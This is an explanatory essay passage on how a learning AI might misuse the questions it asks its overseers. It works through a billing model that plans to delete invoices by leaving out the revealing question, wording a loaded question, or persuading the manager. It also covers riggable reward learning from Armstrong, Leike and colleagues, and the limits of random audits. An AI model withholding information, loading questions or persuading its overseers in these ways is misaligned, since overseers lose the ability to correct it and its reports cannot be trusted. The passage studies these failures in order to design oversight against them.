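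### Leaving out, loading and persuading

Suppose the language model writing billing software for an office manager could make its job easier by deleting old invoices, but predicts that the manager would object. It could misuse its questions in three ways.

The student model could leave out the question that would reveal the problem. It could ask about colours, layouts and payment reminders, follow every answer, and delete the invoices without mentioning them. From the outside, this looks the same as a confident error, but better estimates of uncertainty won't fix it, because the model can already identify the question it should ask.

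The student could word its question to get a particular answer. Suppose a manager would say yes to "Shall I clear out data we no longer need?" but no to "Shall I delete invoices that the tax office might want to see?", and the student asks the first question. The manager still opposes deleting the invoices, so anyone who asks the second question will discover the problem.

The student could also persuade the manager. A week of questions about storage costs and data leaks might convince the manager that old invoices are a liability. The manager would then say yes however the question was worded, even in an independent check. Some changes of mind are improvements, such as when pointing out the flattery in a reply changed the teacher's opinion in the earlier example.

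Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give two conditions that would rule out loading and persuading. Their student learns what to aim for while already acting on it. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, it gives each possible reward function $R$ a probability $P(R\mid h)$. The learning process is unriggable if

$$\sum_h P(h\mid \pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R$$

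is the same for every policy $\pi$ the student might follow, from any point onwards. In other words, the student can't shift the goal it expects to end up with. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world, $\mu$, determine the goal and the student's questions only reveal those facts:

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid \mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

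Their main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the first answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 points, and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. The child would ask its mother even if doing so lost it a point under either career, since it would still get 9 points, compared with 1 for asking its father. In the same way, the billing model chooses its goal by choosing the wording.

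If each parent has a 50% chance of saying "banker", whatever the other says, the process is unriggable because the child can't change the odds by choosing whom to ask. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the right career depends on whom the child asks. The questions reveal an existing fact only if the parents always agree.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid where each move costs 0.1 points. The father stands nearer than the mother, and the money and the stethoscope lie next to the starting point. They took the mother's answer as the correct one:

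| What the parents would say | What the child learned to do | Points by its own reckoning | Points by the mother's answer | Best possible by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each independently, at random | Ask the father, then follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

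In the first row, the child already knows what its mother will say but walks over to ask anyway, because "banker" counts only after she has said it. In the second row, it avoids asking a question whose answer it knows, because its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers until someone answers. This is a formal version of leaving the question out. In the third row, it asks whichever parent is closer.

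Armstrong and colleagues propose to remedy this by tying the goal to something the student can't affect. A student told to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago can't change it. If someone will write the reward an hour from now, the student can try to write it itself. A third option is the reward that someone *would* have written if nobody had switched the student on. The student can't change that reward either, but has to estimate it, and the reward doesn't reflect anything the person learned from the student's good questions.

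On the grid, the remedy amounted to deciding in advance that only the mother's answer counts. For the billing model, someone could settle the wording of the important questions before work starts. But people usually want to correct a system as they go along, and Armstrong and colleagues say that any learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

### What random audits cost

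Random audits are the natural defence against a student that leaves out questions. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes a version in which someone decides whether to check a case only after the student has acted on it. If the student can't predict which cases will be checked, the checked cases can't differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on them is evidence of good behaviour on the others.

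The number of random checks an auditor needs depends on how rare the fault is. By the same calculation as for the parcel surcharge, an auditor needs about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding a fault present in one case in 1,000. That cancels the saving in answers from a student that needed only 12. For a fault in one of Christiano's 100,000 daily questions, the auditor would need about 300,000 checks, which would take 820 years at one a day.

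The fault also does damage until an audit finds it. According to *Handling adversarial errors*, if a person checks 1% of decisions, then for each mistake the student has to unlearn, it makes 99 uncorrected bad decisions on average before one is corrected. That may be tolerable for badly worded emails, but not for payments to the wrong account.

Audits are even weaker when a large answer depends on many small ones. Christiano imagines asking a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check the answer, the system splits the range in half, answers for each half, and compares the results. It then picks one half at random and repeats this until it reaches a single number that a person can check. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, the original answer is wrong, but each audit has a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the mistake. He concludes that something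 has to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising, which brings back the problem of who chooses the questions.

Auditors can check fewer actions if they know where faults are likely. Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, and all the faults are in payments, which make up one action in 50. Then one payment in 20 is faulty, and checking 59 random payments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. But the auditors have to learn where faults are likely from a source other than the student.

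An audit doesn't protect against persuasion either, because a persuaded manager will approve the deleted invoices in the audit too. A better check would be a second manager who has never dealt with the model, or a record of what the first manager said before being persuaded. An audit also doesn't settle whether the student is learning the truth or its teacher's mistakes, since the auditor may make the same mistakes.

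### Restricting who writes the questions

Limits on invented questions mainly protect the teacher. If the student has to choose from a pool someone else collected, or fill in a fixed template, it has less room to ask a loaded question or hide a message in one. But it can still pick only the harmless questions from the pool. The limits also rule out some useful queries, like the imagined driving accidents that let ReQueST learn about danger without a real crash.

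Having another model choose and word the questions deals more directly with omissions, because the student can't avoid a topic just by never raising it. But the questioner doesn't share the student's uncertainty, so it may choose less informative questions. In the earlier image experiments, one network's choices were of little help to another. The questioner could look for cases where several models disagree with the student, but models often make the same mistakes, and similar models might have the same reason to avoid a subject. The student can also influence the questioner if it controls what the questioner sees.

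A sensible arrangement would probably let the student choose most of its questions, have someone else word the important ones, and keep part of the query budget for random checks. The random checks would catch common faults, and a search for disagreements between models would catch some of the rare ones. A rare fault that causes no such disagreement would still go undetected.

### Is choosing the questions as hard as choosing the answers?

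On an online forum, one critic argued that asking an AI which questions people should ask amounts to asking it what people should do. What is worth asking depends on values, so people can rely on the AI's choice only if they have already made it trustworthy. The critic also argued that people make predictable errors in judging answers, so they can't provide a reliable signal for training the AI to do better.

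The best reply is that people can sometimes check a question much more easily than an answer. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a short statement and a proof hundreds of pages long. If someone writes both in Lean, a language for formal mathematics, a program can check the proof, and a person only has to check that the Lean statement matches the original theorem. That still takes care, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

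Most questions about what people want don't come with a program that can check the answer, but a weaker form of the reply still applies to them. The office manager doesn't need to read code to see that "Shall I clear out data we no longer need?" is vague and to ask what data the model means. A fixed rule for choosing questions, such as asking whenever the predictors disagree, also gives the student less freedom than an open invitation to suggest what matters.

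The reply works only for bad questions that reach the teacher. To notice that nobody has asked about invoices, the manager would have to know that invoices are at risk, which is the information the model is withholding. The objection is largely right about omissions, so someone other than the student has to ask some of the questions.
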